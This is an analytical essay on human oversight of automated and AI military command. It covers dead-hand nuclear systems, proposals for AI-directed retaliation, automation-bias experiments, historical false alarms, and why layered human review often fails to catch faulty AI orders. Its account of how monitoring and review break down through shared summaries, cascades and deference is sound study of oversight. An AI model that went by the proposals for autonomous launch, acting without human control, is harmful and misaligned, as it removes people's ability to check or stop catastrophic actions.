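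More training could not have solved this, because the crew needed working communications to check the machine's conclusion and received launch authority only when communications had failed. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false, was at least in touch with his superiors.

A crew member might have refused anyway, out of doubt or horror. But after the command rockets had flown, refusals further down the chain of command might not have mattered. Ryabikhin says Russia can launch its missiles even if the personnel at the missile units are dead.

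Some Soviet engineers considered human judgement less reliable than an algorithm. Ryabikhin describes how the designers of the satellite warning system first planned a visual channel, which would let an operator evaluate the situation alongside the automatic channel, but later dropped it. They argued that highly qualified professionals had written and repeatedly checked the algorithm, whereas an operator had less training and might be upset. The operator could still use a separate channel to argue that a warning was mistaken. The designers had a point about routine errors, but no one can check an algorithm against a real nuclear attack in peacetime.

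### Testing automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more persuasive. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the baseline version, Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces and adds only that Russia could detect such an attack. In the explicit versions, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign of an attack. These versions differ in whether Putin keeps the decision to launch or an AI system launches automatically when Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO's move.

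The experiment included 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024. Everyone read the baseline version first. Members of the public then read one of the two explicit versions, while the MPs read both in random order.

Explicit threats of either kind worked better than the vague one. In the first public sample, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. The effect of automation was less consistent. The table compares the automated threat with the one Putin controlled.

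| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia carries out the threat | Opposition to crossing the line | Perceived chance of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12 points higher | Higher | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs | No significant difference | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first sample, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 11% when Putin controlled it. Among MPs, automation reduced support for crossing the line by about 9 percentage points, but the MPs estimated the chance of nuclear use at 39% in both cases.

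The MPs became more willing to yield to a machine without thinking it more likely to fire. This counts against the theory, which holds that people yield because they think it more likely to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the attacker, or may have thought an unprecedented threat would make backing down easier to explain to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation.

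The change of wording between the two public samples is more relevant to overriding. The first group read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for the later samples, partly because a real system might well include an override. Automation still made the threat more credible to the public, so it may add credibility even if the target has not been told that nobody can intervene.

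Participants in all three samples also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. That would be hard to establish in a real crisis, and Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubt about it could weaken the threat. Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia, since they made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than the vague threat did. Automated launch systems could raise the risk of nuclear use, and Schwartz and Horowitz write that their findings do "not at all suggest that states should adopt these systems".

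### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019, Lowther and McGiffin argued for an American system because the time available to respond to an attack was shrinking. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, land-based missiles about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles about 15. They feared that hypersonic and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president with six minutes or less, too little to detect an attack, choose a response and transmit the order. They proposed that the president choose responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces. It would do more than Perimeter did, because it would assess the incoming attack as well as check whether the leaders were still in contact.

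*Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) summarised the idea as giving AI control over the launch button. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019), Lowther complained that critics had attacked a straw man, because AI was only one of the article's four options. The others were forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of pre-emptive attack, and new weapons that would put rivals under the same time pressure. He also objected that critics expected perfection from AI but not from people, who make mistakes under stress.

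O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that the threat had not changed much. Over long distances, hypersonic glide vehicles are slower than ordinary ballistic missiles, so they give a president more warning. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could surprise Washington, but they had been able to do so for decades. O'Brien also doubted that a machine could handle the data it would get in a war. Unlike a Go program, which always has the correct position of the stones, it would have to work while the enemy fed false information to sensors and destroyed the networks behind them.

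O'Brien's best argument is that cheaper remedies exist. The United States keeps ballistic missile submarines at sea, and it could give their commanders letters of last resort, which are sealed instructions from a leader. It could also add mobile command posts and restore mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft. If submarines can retaliate a day later, a president doesn't need to decide in six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin objected to relying on survivable forces because many Americans would die in the first strike. But automated retaliation would not stop the incoming missiles either. It would mainly save land-based missiles from destruction in their silos, and would save lives only if it deterred the attack.

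In 2024, Lowther and McGiffin added safeguards. A new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would only remind the president of that choice. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the enemy that it had been switched. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before data moved forward, and any disagreement would go to a person.

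Manual mode seems useful, especially since presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises. The safeguards on automatic mode are weaker than they look. Algorithms that share a faulty satellite feed can all make the same mistake, which Lowther and McGiffin would address by continuing to confirm satellite warnings by radar. If the algorithms disagree, a person would have to step in during the same few minutes that supposedly leave no time for human judgement. The president might also choose a response soon after an election and no longer want it three years later, in which case the system could malfunction even if it executed that response perfectly.

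### Who is likely to automate

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) argues that a state's temptation to automate nuclear retaliation depends on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a first strike. A confident state gains little from a faster but less reliable system, while one that fears losing its weapons or leaders has more reason to accept the risk. Horowitz thinks this may explain why senior American officials have been unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear roles while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear platforms. He expects North Korea or even Pakistan to be more tempted. Autocrats who distrust their own officers may have a further motive to automate.

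Militaries also want weapons that work, and leaders usually dislike limiting their own options. Horowitz therefore doubts that most countries will fully automate warning or launch. He admits there isn't yet enough evidence to test his theory. A state that feels safe today might also lose that confidence if AI helps an enemy track its mobile launchers and submarines.

Even if Horowitz is right, a state's confidence that it could retaliate removes only one motive for automation. A state whose submarines are safe does not need a dead hand for retaliation, but it might still want one to make an aggressive threat believable, as Russia does in the Estonia scenario. The weak results among MPs suggest that the state would not gain much by this.

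### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The United States had already said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and that year it issued a paper on responsible nuclear practices with Britain and France. In spring 2026, Horowitz gave China, France, Britain and the United States as examples of states that have said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. He did not include Russia, which inherited Perimeter.

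A promise of human control does not specify how much the human must know. Perimeter would arguably have satisfied it, since officers in its crew made the final decision. So would a president who approved whatever a warning system recommended. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the Pentagon plans to connect nuclear command to a joint command network in which AI organises and analyses information for commanders. The plan is formally compatible with human control, but it gives AI more influence over what the humans see.

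These promises are also hard to check. Arms control treaties such as New START, which limited American and Russian warheads until it expired in February 2026, covered physical things that inspectors could measure. Under an earlier treaty, inspectors distinguished two Russian missiles that looked identical from outside by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz say that there is no comparable test for AI, so if a state promised to keep a person in charge of its missiles, its rivals would have to trust it.

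## Telling a faulty order from a sound one

Suppose headquarters orders an engineer to take a convoy over a mountain pass, although the valley road is shorter. The engineer cannot tell from the order alone whether headquarters knows something the engineer does not or the planning system has confused two maps.

Subordinates should expect some sound orders to look strange. There would be little point in putting a system above people if it only issued orders they would have thought of themselves. A unit told to sit idle for a week may find the order absurd, even though the plan needs a reserve. The better the system is, the less a subordinate can infer from strangeness alone about whether an order is faulty.

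### Genuine orders and sound orders

Subordinates can usually authenticate an order, meaning they can check where it came from. In an American Minuteman missile crew, for example, two officers compare a code in the launch order with a code from a sealed envelope. If the codes match, the order is genuine and the crew must carry it out. The procedure protects against impostors, but a matching code is no evidence that the order is wise, lawful or sane.

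Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, noticed this gap in 1973 while training for such a crew. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?*, he asked his teacher after class how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". President Richard Nixon was then in the middle of the Watergate scandal. Hering had assumed that some check prevented one man from ordering a launch on a whim.

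The Air Force took Hering off the course. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), by the journalist Ron Rosenbaum, describes the hearing that followed. Hering told a board of inquiry that his oath required him to carry out only lawful orders, so he needed to know whether a launch order was lawful. The Air Force answered that this was beyond his "need to know". Hering, who had been expecting a promotion to lieutenant colonel, appealed for two years, lost, left the service and became a long-haul truck driver. Decades later he told Rosenbaum that he would ask the question again.

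The Air Force had good reasons not to want launch crews judging the president's state of mind. A crew in an underground capsule has minutes to act and no intelligence of its own, so its guess would be poor. An enemy who expected crews to debate their orders might also fear retaliation less. These are reasons to put the check elsewhere in the chain, but Hering was asking whether any check existed. Rosenbaum's answer is that none did, because a president could order a launch without consulting anybody.

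James Schlesinger, Nixon's secretary of defense, reportedly improvised a check by sending word down the chain of command that anyone who received an unusual order from the president should confirm it with him first. Schlesinger was much better placed than a missile crew to judge such an order, but the check still relied on subordinates to recognise that an order was unusual.

An AI system at the top would have the same problem. A digital signature could prove that an order came from the system and that nobody had altered it on the way, but it couldn't prove that the order was sound, because a malfunctioning system would still put valid signatures on its faulty orders.

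Human commanders can also issue genuine orders based on false information. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN report, from four anonymous sources, that American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report written with AI assistance had indicated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components, but the analyst had misidentified the cargo. According to Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026), military planes were already in the air when someone found the mistake. The aircrews could presumably have authenticated their orders, but they had no way to check the cargo.

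Keating interviewed Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford. She said that bad intelligence officers had always failed to ask where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source. How the analyst used AI and how the error was found are not public, so the incident is weak evidence about who is best placed to catch such mistakes.

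### How much a doubt is worth

When subordinates can't check an order directly, they may still have a feeling that something is wrong. How seriously to take this feeling depends on how common faulty orders are. Suppose that one order in 1,000 is faulty, and that an operator feels doubt about 80% of faulty orders and 5% of sound ones. Out of 100,000 orders, 100 are faulty and the operator doubts 80 of them. The other 99,900 are sound, and the operator doubts 4,995 of those. Only 80 of the 5,075 doubted orders are faulty, or about 1.6%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

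P(faulty | doubt) = (0.001 × 0.8) ÷ (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.016

The doubt raises the probability of a fault about 16-fold, but sound orders are so much more common than faulty ones that most doubts still concern sound orders. Whether a 1.6% chance of a fault is enough to hold up an order depends on the harm a delay would cause and the damage a faulty order would do.

One independent piece of evidence can greatly change the figure. Suppose the operator radios a scout at the bridge on the convoy's route. The scout reports a problem for 90% of faulty orders and 2% of sound ones, and errs for reasons unrelated to the operator's doubts.

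| What the operator has to go on | Chance that the order is faulty |
|---|---|
| Nothing except the usual rate of faults | 0.1% |
| A doubt | 1.6% |
| A doubt, and a colleague who doubts the order for the same reason from the same screen | 1.6% |
| A doubt, and a scout who reports a problem | 42% |
| A doubt, and two independent scouts who both report a problem | 97% |
| A doubt, and a scout who finds nothing wrong | 0.2% |

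The colleague adds nothing because both people are reacting to the same information, and an error in it can mislead several reviewers at once. The scout is useful because a mistake on the operator's screen does not change what the scout can see. A radio link to the bridge may therefore do more to help detect a faulty order than another officer at headquarters would.

Strange but sound orders make an operator's doubt a less reliable sign that an order is faulty. If the system becomes more inventive and the operator starts to doubt 20% of sound orders instead of 5%, the chance that a doubted order is faulty falls from 1.6% to 0.4%, even though the operator is as good at spotting faulty orders as before.

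Faults may also come in clusters. A wrong setting in a planning system could spoil every order about bridges until someone corrects it. If one order in ten is faulty during such a period, the same doubt means a 64% chance of a fault. An operator should therefore take a doubt much more seriously the day after a faulty order, but can do so only if someone has told them about that order.

### The false alarms of June 1980

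American officers had to weigh a display against other evidence when false warnings of a Soviet attack appeared in June 1980. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs the events from declassified documents in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). NORAD, the North American air defence command, received data from every warning satellite and radar. Three other command centres received direct data only from the sensors that detect submarine-launched missiles, and relied on a display of NORAD's analysis for everything else.

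At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, the display at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), one of the three, showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. In one official account, SAC staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Its display later showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and another display, probably at the Pentagon, showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. Officers kept escalating the alert even though, by one account, every command post was convinced the data were wrong. It took 32 minutes to end the emergency conference.

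The cause was a faulty 47-cent computer chip. NORAD continuously sent the other centres a message with the number of incoming missiles, partly to test the circuits, and the chip had begun inserting 2s at random. Authentication would not have caught the error, because the messages did come from NORAD. The officers could recognise it because they had sensor data and a telephone line to NORAD, neither of which depended on the chip.

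Three days later, the false missile warnings returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. SAC started its bombers' engines again and stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the other centres had ended their conference. Podvig finds this hard to justify, because by then everyone knew the system was producing errors. In SAC's defence, starting engines is easy to reverse, and bombers caught on the ground in a real attack would have been lost.

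Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees little if checklists give too much weight to what a screen shows. He asks readers to imagine that the screen had shown an AI's assessment instead of a row of numbers. Calling NORAD might then not help, because NORAD might not know how the AI had reached its assessment. In 1980 the fault lay between NORAD and the centres below it, so the officers could get a better answer by calling upward. If the faulty system is itself at the top, they would have to find evidence against it elsewhere.

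### Weak and strong automation bias

People sometimes have good contrary evidence and fail to use it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without looking at readily available evidence against it, as when a convoy captain never opens a photograph of the collapsed bridge. In the strong form, the person sees the evidence and follows the system anyway, as when the captain studies the photograph but drives on, assuming the system must know better.

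A rule that the captain must open the photograph could fix the weak form but would do little about the strong one. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as closer to negligence, but they find the strong form troubling because operators give up their own judgement when they have a duty to exercise it.

In a chain of command, the strong form is also hard to distinguish from obedience. The captain who keeps driving the convoy toward the bridge may trust the system, or may doubt it and still feel bound by the order, and an observer would see the same thing in either case.

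Either form can lead to an error of commission (acting on a wrong cue) or an error of omission (failing to act because the system gave no alert). Errors of omission seem especially hard for subordinates to correct because there is no order to question, as when the system should order the villagers' local commander to evacuate them but does not.

In a 1992 study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist in a simulated engine fire advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, but 75% of the pilots followed it, compared with 25% who made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. These figures do not show how many pilots overlooked the instruments and how many read them but deferred to the checklist.

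The Patriot missile system's mistakes in the 2003 Iraq war look more like the strong form. Its operators had noticed that some displays were wrong but still accepted its classification of friendly aircraft as threats, and three aircrew died.

Experience does not reliably protect people from automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which wrong suggestions from an AI made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. In a 1998 study, experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Automation bias also tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action, as an order does, instead of just helping with the analysis.

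A mistake made with an AI is automation bias only if the person who made it had contrary evidence available. Keating calls the report on the Chinese ship a textbook case, but nobody outside the investigation knows whether the analyst had such evidence available.

### Experiments on identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) measured how readily people defer to a machine in a military task. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail.

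After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant played ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide. In most rounds, a teammate then suggested an answer, and the participant could keep or change their first answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the teammate had finished "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it, and whether the suggestion was right.

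Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a suggestion. When the teammate was an AI, people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers. The table gives the predicted chance of changing an answer after advice from the AI, with other factors held constant.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
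| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience of use | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn explain the curve as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it. People who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot also know its limits. Other influences were modest. Describing the AI as fully tested raised the rate of switching by about 1.7 percentage points, and the harder rounds raised it by about 3.5. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

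The experiment measured whether participants changed their answers, and changing an answer is not always a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who can barely do the task may be sensible to defer, so the curve is better evidence of who defers than of who defers wrongly. There is some evidence that knowing more about AI also makes people better at judging when to defer. Among people who did badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected an error rather than creating one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

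*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful look was enough to find the right answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. When only the rounds in which the AI was wrong were counted, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

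The cadets also considered the adviser's reliability, switching nearly twice as often when it had finished testing as when it had not. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. This is encouraging because it suggests that people can learn to match their trust to a system's record.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, and infer that people are more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. The 45% figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI and the cadet agreed from the start. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and had an AI adviser in about 44% of them, or about 519 rounds in total, and the analysis covers 516. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after learning that the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. The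 finding about wrong advice does not have this problem, because it counts only people who changed their answers.

There are other reasons for caution about the cadets' advantage. They took the test three years after the civilians, and ChatGPT appeared in between. They were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right against the civilians' 52%, although their advantage in resisting bad advice remained after statistical adjustment for this. And they changed their answers less often, in 14% of rounds against 23%, so some of that resistance may have been reluctance to change their minds. Such reluctance would protect an officer from a faulty system but would also make the officer more likely to reject good advice from a sound one.

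More importantly for a chain of command, the adviser in both experiments was a teammate whom people could ignore without consequences, whereas a superior's order carries a duty to obey. Cadets who judge a teammate's suggestions well might still be much worse at noticing a faulty order from a superior.

### What Petrov did in 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is the most famous person to have caught a machine's mistake. Kania (2018) writes in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* that only his willingness to question a warning system averted catastrophe. Keating thinks people have someone like Petrov in mind when they ask for a human in the loop.

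Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from new Soviet satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think high clouds over a missile base in Montana probably reflected sunlight into a satellite's infrared sensors. According to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), a note that accompanies the reprint of their article, Petrov decided the alarm was false less than five minutes after it began, largely on a guess.

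He had three main grounds for doubt:

- **Too few missiles:** his training had taught him to expect hundreds in an American attack, as Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, explains.
- **An unreliable system:** he knew that the satellite system had flaws.
- **No confirmation:** neither telescopes nor ground radar had detected any missiles.

The number of missiles was good evidence because Petrov's knowledge of American strategy did not come from the computer. That evidence would have misled him if the United States had begun an attack with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership.

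The lack of radar detections was much weaker evidence when he made his decision. Forden and colleagues estimate that radar could give about 15 minutes' warning and the satellites about 30, so in a real attack the radars would also have shown nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* likewise notes that the radars would have picked up the missiles only minutes later.

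The base rate also favored Petrov's judgment that the alarm was false. Podvig's article on the American alarms reports 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year about possible missile launches in 1979 and 1980, none of which concerned a real attack on the United States. An officer who declared every such alarm false would have been right every time, so Petrov's one correct judgment is little evidence of how well people can tell false alarms from real ones. The base rate usually counts against someone who doubts an order, because most orders are sound.

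Petrov was also not disobeying anyone, since nobody had ordered him to launch a missile and his centre's job was to validate what the satellites reported. Keating writes that he decided not to alert his superiors, but in Korducki's account he phoned his commanders and said the alarm was false. The computer had already sent the alert to the general staff automatically.

Podvig told Korducki that Petrov was several layers down the chain and could neither have approved a retaliatory launch nor stopped one. He believes that Soviet leaders would have waited for direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing, so this warning alone would not have led to a launch. If he is right, Petrov's report was useful, but a mistaken report from another officer would probably not have started a war.

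The case is therefore evidence that someone who has independent knowledge, and whose job includes checking a sensor, can reject its reading and tell their superiors. It is only weak evidence that subordinates would recognise a faulty order from a superior or could stop one.

Podvig still thinks Petrov's decision took courage, because the Soviet military was proud of its computerised system. Investigators later examined Petrov's conduct. He believed they wanted to make him a scapegoat so that nobody would have to admit the military had rushed flawed equipment into service.

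## Layers of human review

A dozen people may handle an order as it passes through a headquarters, a regional command and a unit before any truck moves, but only those who check it against something else can catch a mistake in it. The same mistake may also mislead several of them at once.

### Reviewing and relaying

A layer reviews an order if its people compare it with something they know and can hold it back when the two disagree. If they only confirm where the order came from, put it into the local format and pass it on, the layer is relaying it. Many layers do some of each. When headquarters sends a convoy over a bridge, the regional fuel officer may check whether the trucks can carry enough diesel but know nothing about the bridge. That officer reviews the fuel part of the order and relays the rest, so the number of reviewers depends on which fault they would need to catch.

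Regional staff normally relay orders from the top, since reopening every question would defeat the purpose of a direct chain of command. But relays can add faults by garbling what they pass on. If headquarters issues one faulty order in 1,000, and each of four relays garbles another one in 1,000, about five in 1,000 are faulty when they reach the engineers.

An office's records are good evidence of whether it reviews orders or only relays them. The operator in the earlier example doubted 5% of sound orders. An office that acted on such doubts would send back about 250 of every 5,000 orders, nearly all of them sound. An office that has sent back none is probably only relaying them, unless its staff settle their doubts by telephone and leave no record.

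### Errors that every reviewer misses

Suppose three officers actually review each order, and each misses 65% of the faulty ones. If they miss them independently, about 27% of faulty orders get past all three (0.65³), so three rather poor reviewers would together stop almost three quarters of them.

Now suppose all three officers work from the AI's own summary of the reports, and half of all errors can't be detected from it, perhaps because it omits the engineers' message that the bridge has collapsed. Each officer misses 30% of the other errors. Each still misses 65% overall (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), but about 51% of faulty orders now get past all three (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3³).

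| Reviewers | Faulty orders missed by all, independent errors | Faulty orders missed by all, same summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 42% | 55% |
| 3 | 27% | 51% |
| 10 | 1% | 50% |

After the third reviewer, adding more people who read the summary catches almost no more errors. It helps more if one of the three telephones the bridge instead. Even if that reviewer still misses 65% of errors, but for reasons unrelated to the summary, the share of errors that all three miss falls from 51% to about 35%.

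To discover the shared error, headquarters would have to plant faulty orders in an exercise and count how many get past both officers. Grading officers one at a time would not reveal it, because each misses 65% of faulty orders whether or not their errors are shared. Telling 42% from 55% reliably would take well over a hundred planted orders, which is a lot for an exercise but not for a system that issues thousands of orders a year.

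Officers could go back to the original reports, but they may do so less often as they get used to the summary. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, a habit similar to automation bias. Some relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong.

### When everyone must approve

Extra reviewers also stop sound orders. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed this trade-off in 1986 by comparing two kinds of organisation. In what they called a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it in turn. In a polyarchy, it needs approval from only one person. As *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) summarises the result, hierarchies filter out more bad projects but may also reject good ones, while polyarchies accept more good projects and potentially more bad ones.

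The size of the effect is easy to calculate for three independent reviewers who each approve 65% of faulty orders and 95% of sound ones.

| Rule | Faulty orders that go through | Sound orders that go through |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 65% | 95% |
| All three must approve | 27% | 86% |
| Two of the three must approve | 72% | 99% |
| Any one may approve | 96% | Nearly 100% |

A majority vote lets through more faulty orders than a single reviewer does, because each reviewer is more likely than not to approve a faulty order and voting amplifies that tendency.

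Whether to require all three signatures depends on how common faulty orders are and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) combines these in one formula for an organisation's expected loss:

loss = (share of good proposals rejected) + *κ* × (share of bad proposals accepted)

Here *κ* is the ratio of bad proposals to good ones, multiplied by the ratio of the harm from accepting a bad one to the harm from rejecting a good one. If one order in 1,000 is faulty, going from one reviewer to three is worthwhile only if a faulty order does at least 250 times as much harm as blocking a sound one. If the three reviewers share the AI's summary, the threshold rises to about 680, assuming they still block sound orders independently.

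An order to shell a town could easily meet either threshold, but an order to resurface a road probably wouldn't meet either. The case for several reviewers is also much stronger if headquarters can explain a sound order that someone has blocked and get it moving again within the hour, because blocking it then does little harm.

Reviewing also takes people and time. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) included the cost of evaluation when they worked out the best size for each kind of organisation and how much agreement a committee should require. Because of that cost, adding another level of review is not always worthwhile.

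Under the Moore–Shannon theorem, a more optimistic result from engineering, enough unreliable components, arranged correctly, make a completely reliable system. Sah (1991) points out that this requires infinitely many components, which would cost an infinite amount. Shared errors are another obstacle. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) notes that Sah and Stiglitz's model treats different reviewers' errors as independent.

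In a hierarchy as Sah and Stiglitz define it, a project needs approval at every level, so a layer counts as a level only if it has a veto. A military chain of command often doesn't fit this definition, because the people who receive an order from the top have a duty to pass it on.

Part of a chain can even work as a polyarchy, where one approval is enough. If the regional command can replace any captain who refuses to lead a convoy, the convoy leaves as soon as one captain agrees. If three captains are available and each would refuse a faulty order 35% of the time, the convoy leaves on 96% of faulty orders. Pre-delegation of nuclear launch authority to several commanders has the same structure.

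### Signatures that add no evidence

Reviewers can usually see who signed an order before them, and they are sensible to take those signatures into account. But if everyone does so, the later signatures may add no evidence. Economists call this an information cascade.

Suppose headquarters sends only doubtful orders for review, so that half of them are faulty. Each officer's own check of an order is right 70% of the time. Officers approve an order if it seems more likely to be sound than faulty, and follow their own check when the chances are even.

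1. The first officer signs only if the order looks sound.
2. The second officer sees one signature. If the order looks faulty to the second officer, the two looks cancel out, so the officer follows the second look and rejects it. A second signature therefore also means that the order looked sound.
3. The third officer sees two signatures. Even if the order looks faulty to the third officer, two favourable looks outweigh one unfavourable one, and the order is still 70% likely to be sound. The third officer signs either way.
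4. The fourth officer knows that the third would have signed either way, so the fourth learns nothing from that signature and signs either way too.

When an order has ten signatures, only two of them add information about whether it is sound, and the chance that it is sound is about 84%. If ten officers had each judged it separately and all approved, the chance would be over 99.9%. Nobody in the cascade has been lazy, since even the seventh officer may have studied a photograph of the broken bridge and still concluded that six colleagues were more likely to be right.

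In a cascade, unlike a shared error, evidence against the order exists somewhere in the chain, but nobody passes it on. The third officer could end the cascade by writing "the bridge looks down" beside the signature, which would give the fourth officer evidence to weigh. Officers would also delay the cascade if they gave their own observations more weight than the arithmetic justifies.

With an AI at the top, the cascade can begin with the first person. Suppose 95% of the system's orders are sound, and an officer with the same 70% accuracy judges one of them faulty. That order is still 89% likely to be sound, so the officer should sign it unless a faulty order would do more than about eight times as much harm as blocking a sound one. The same reasoning applies to the next officer, who learns nothing from the first signature.

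If four officers each had an unfavourable look at the order and compared notes, the chance that it was sound would fall to 39%. But if each signed without comment, the file would show four approvals and none of their doubts.

### The two-person rule

Nuclear forces use a safeguard that requires two people to act together. In an American Minuteman launch centre, both officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. This two-person rule is meant to stop unauthorised acts, such as a launch by an officer who has gone mad or joined the enemy.

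The two-person rule works well against unauthorized launches. If one officer in 10,000 would at some point try to launch without an order, the chance that both members of a crew would is one in 100 million, as long as neither persuades the other. An officer doesn't need to know anything about world politics to stop a rogue colleague, because both can see that no valid order has arrived.

The rule does much less to stop an authorised order that is wrong, because a valid code obliges both officers to proceed. If each would carry out a valid order 99% of the time, the pair would carry it out 98% of the time, however bad the reasons behind it. On these invented figures, the second officer makes an unauthorised launch 10,000 times less likely but a wrong, authorised one only 1% less likely. Major Hering's question about the president's sanity was about wrong but authorised launches, which the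 rule does not address.

The same would be true below an AI commander. Requiring two people to change the system's settings, or to send anything in its name, would make it much harder for a lone saboteur to forge its orders. The rule would not stop a faulty order that the system itself sent through the proper channel. To stop such an order, the second person would need a different source of information and permission to act on it.

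### The Chinese ship

The false report that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear weapons components circulated in the American military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from CNN's four sources. Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report immediately caused alarm.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the report came about. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, using information from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and produced a wrong conclusion about the cargo. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was commercial or built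 for the government.

The analyst did not catch the mistake, then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and circulated it. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the report was "formatted like any other" and that commanders treated it as accurate. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

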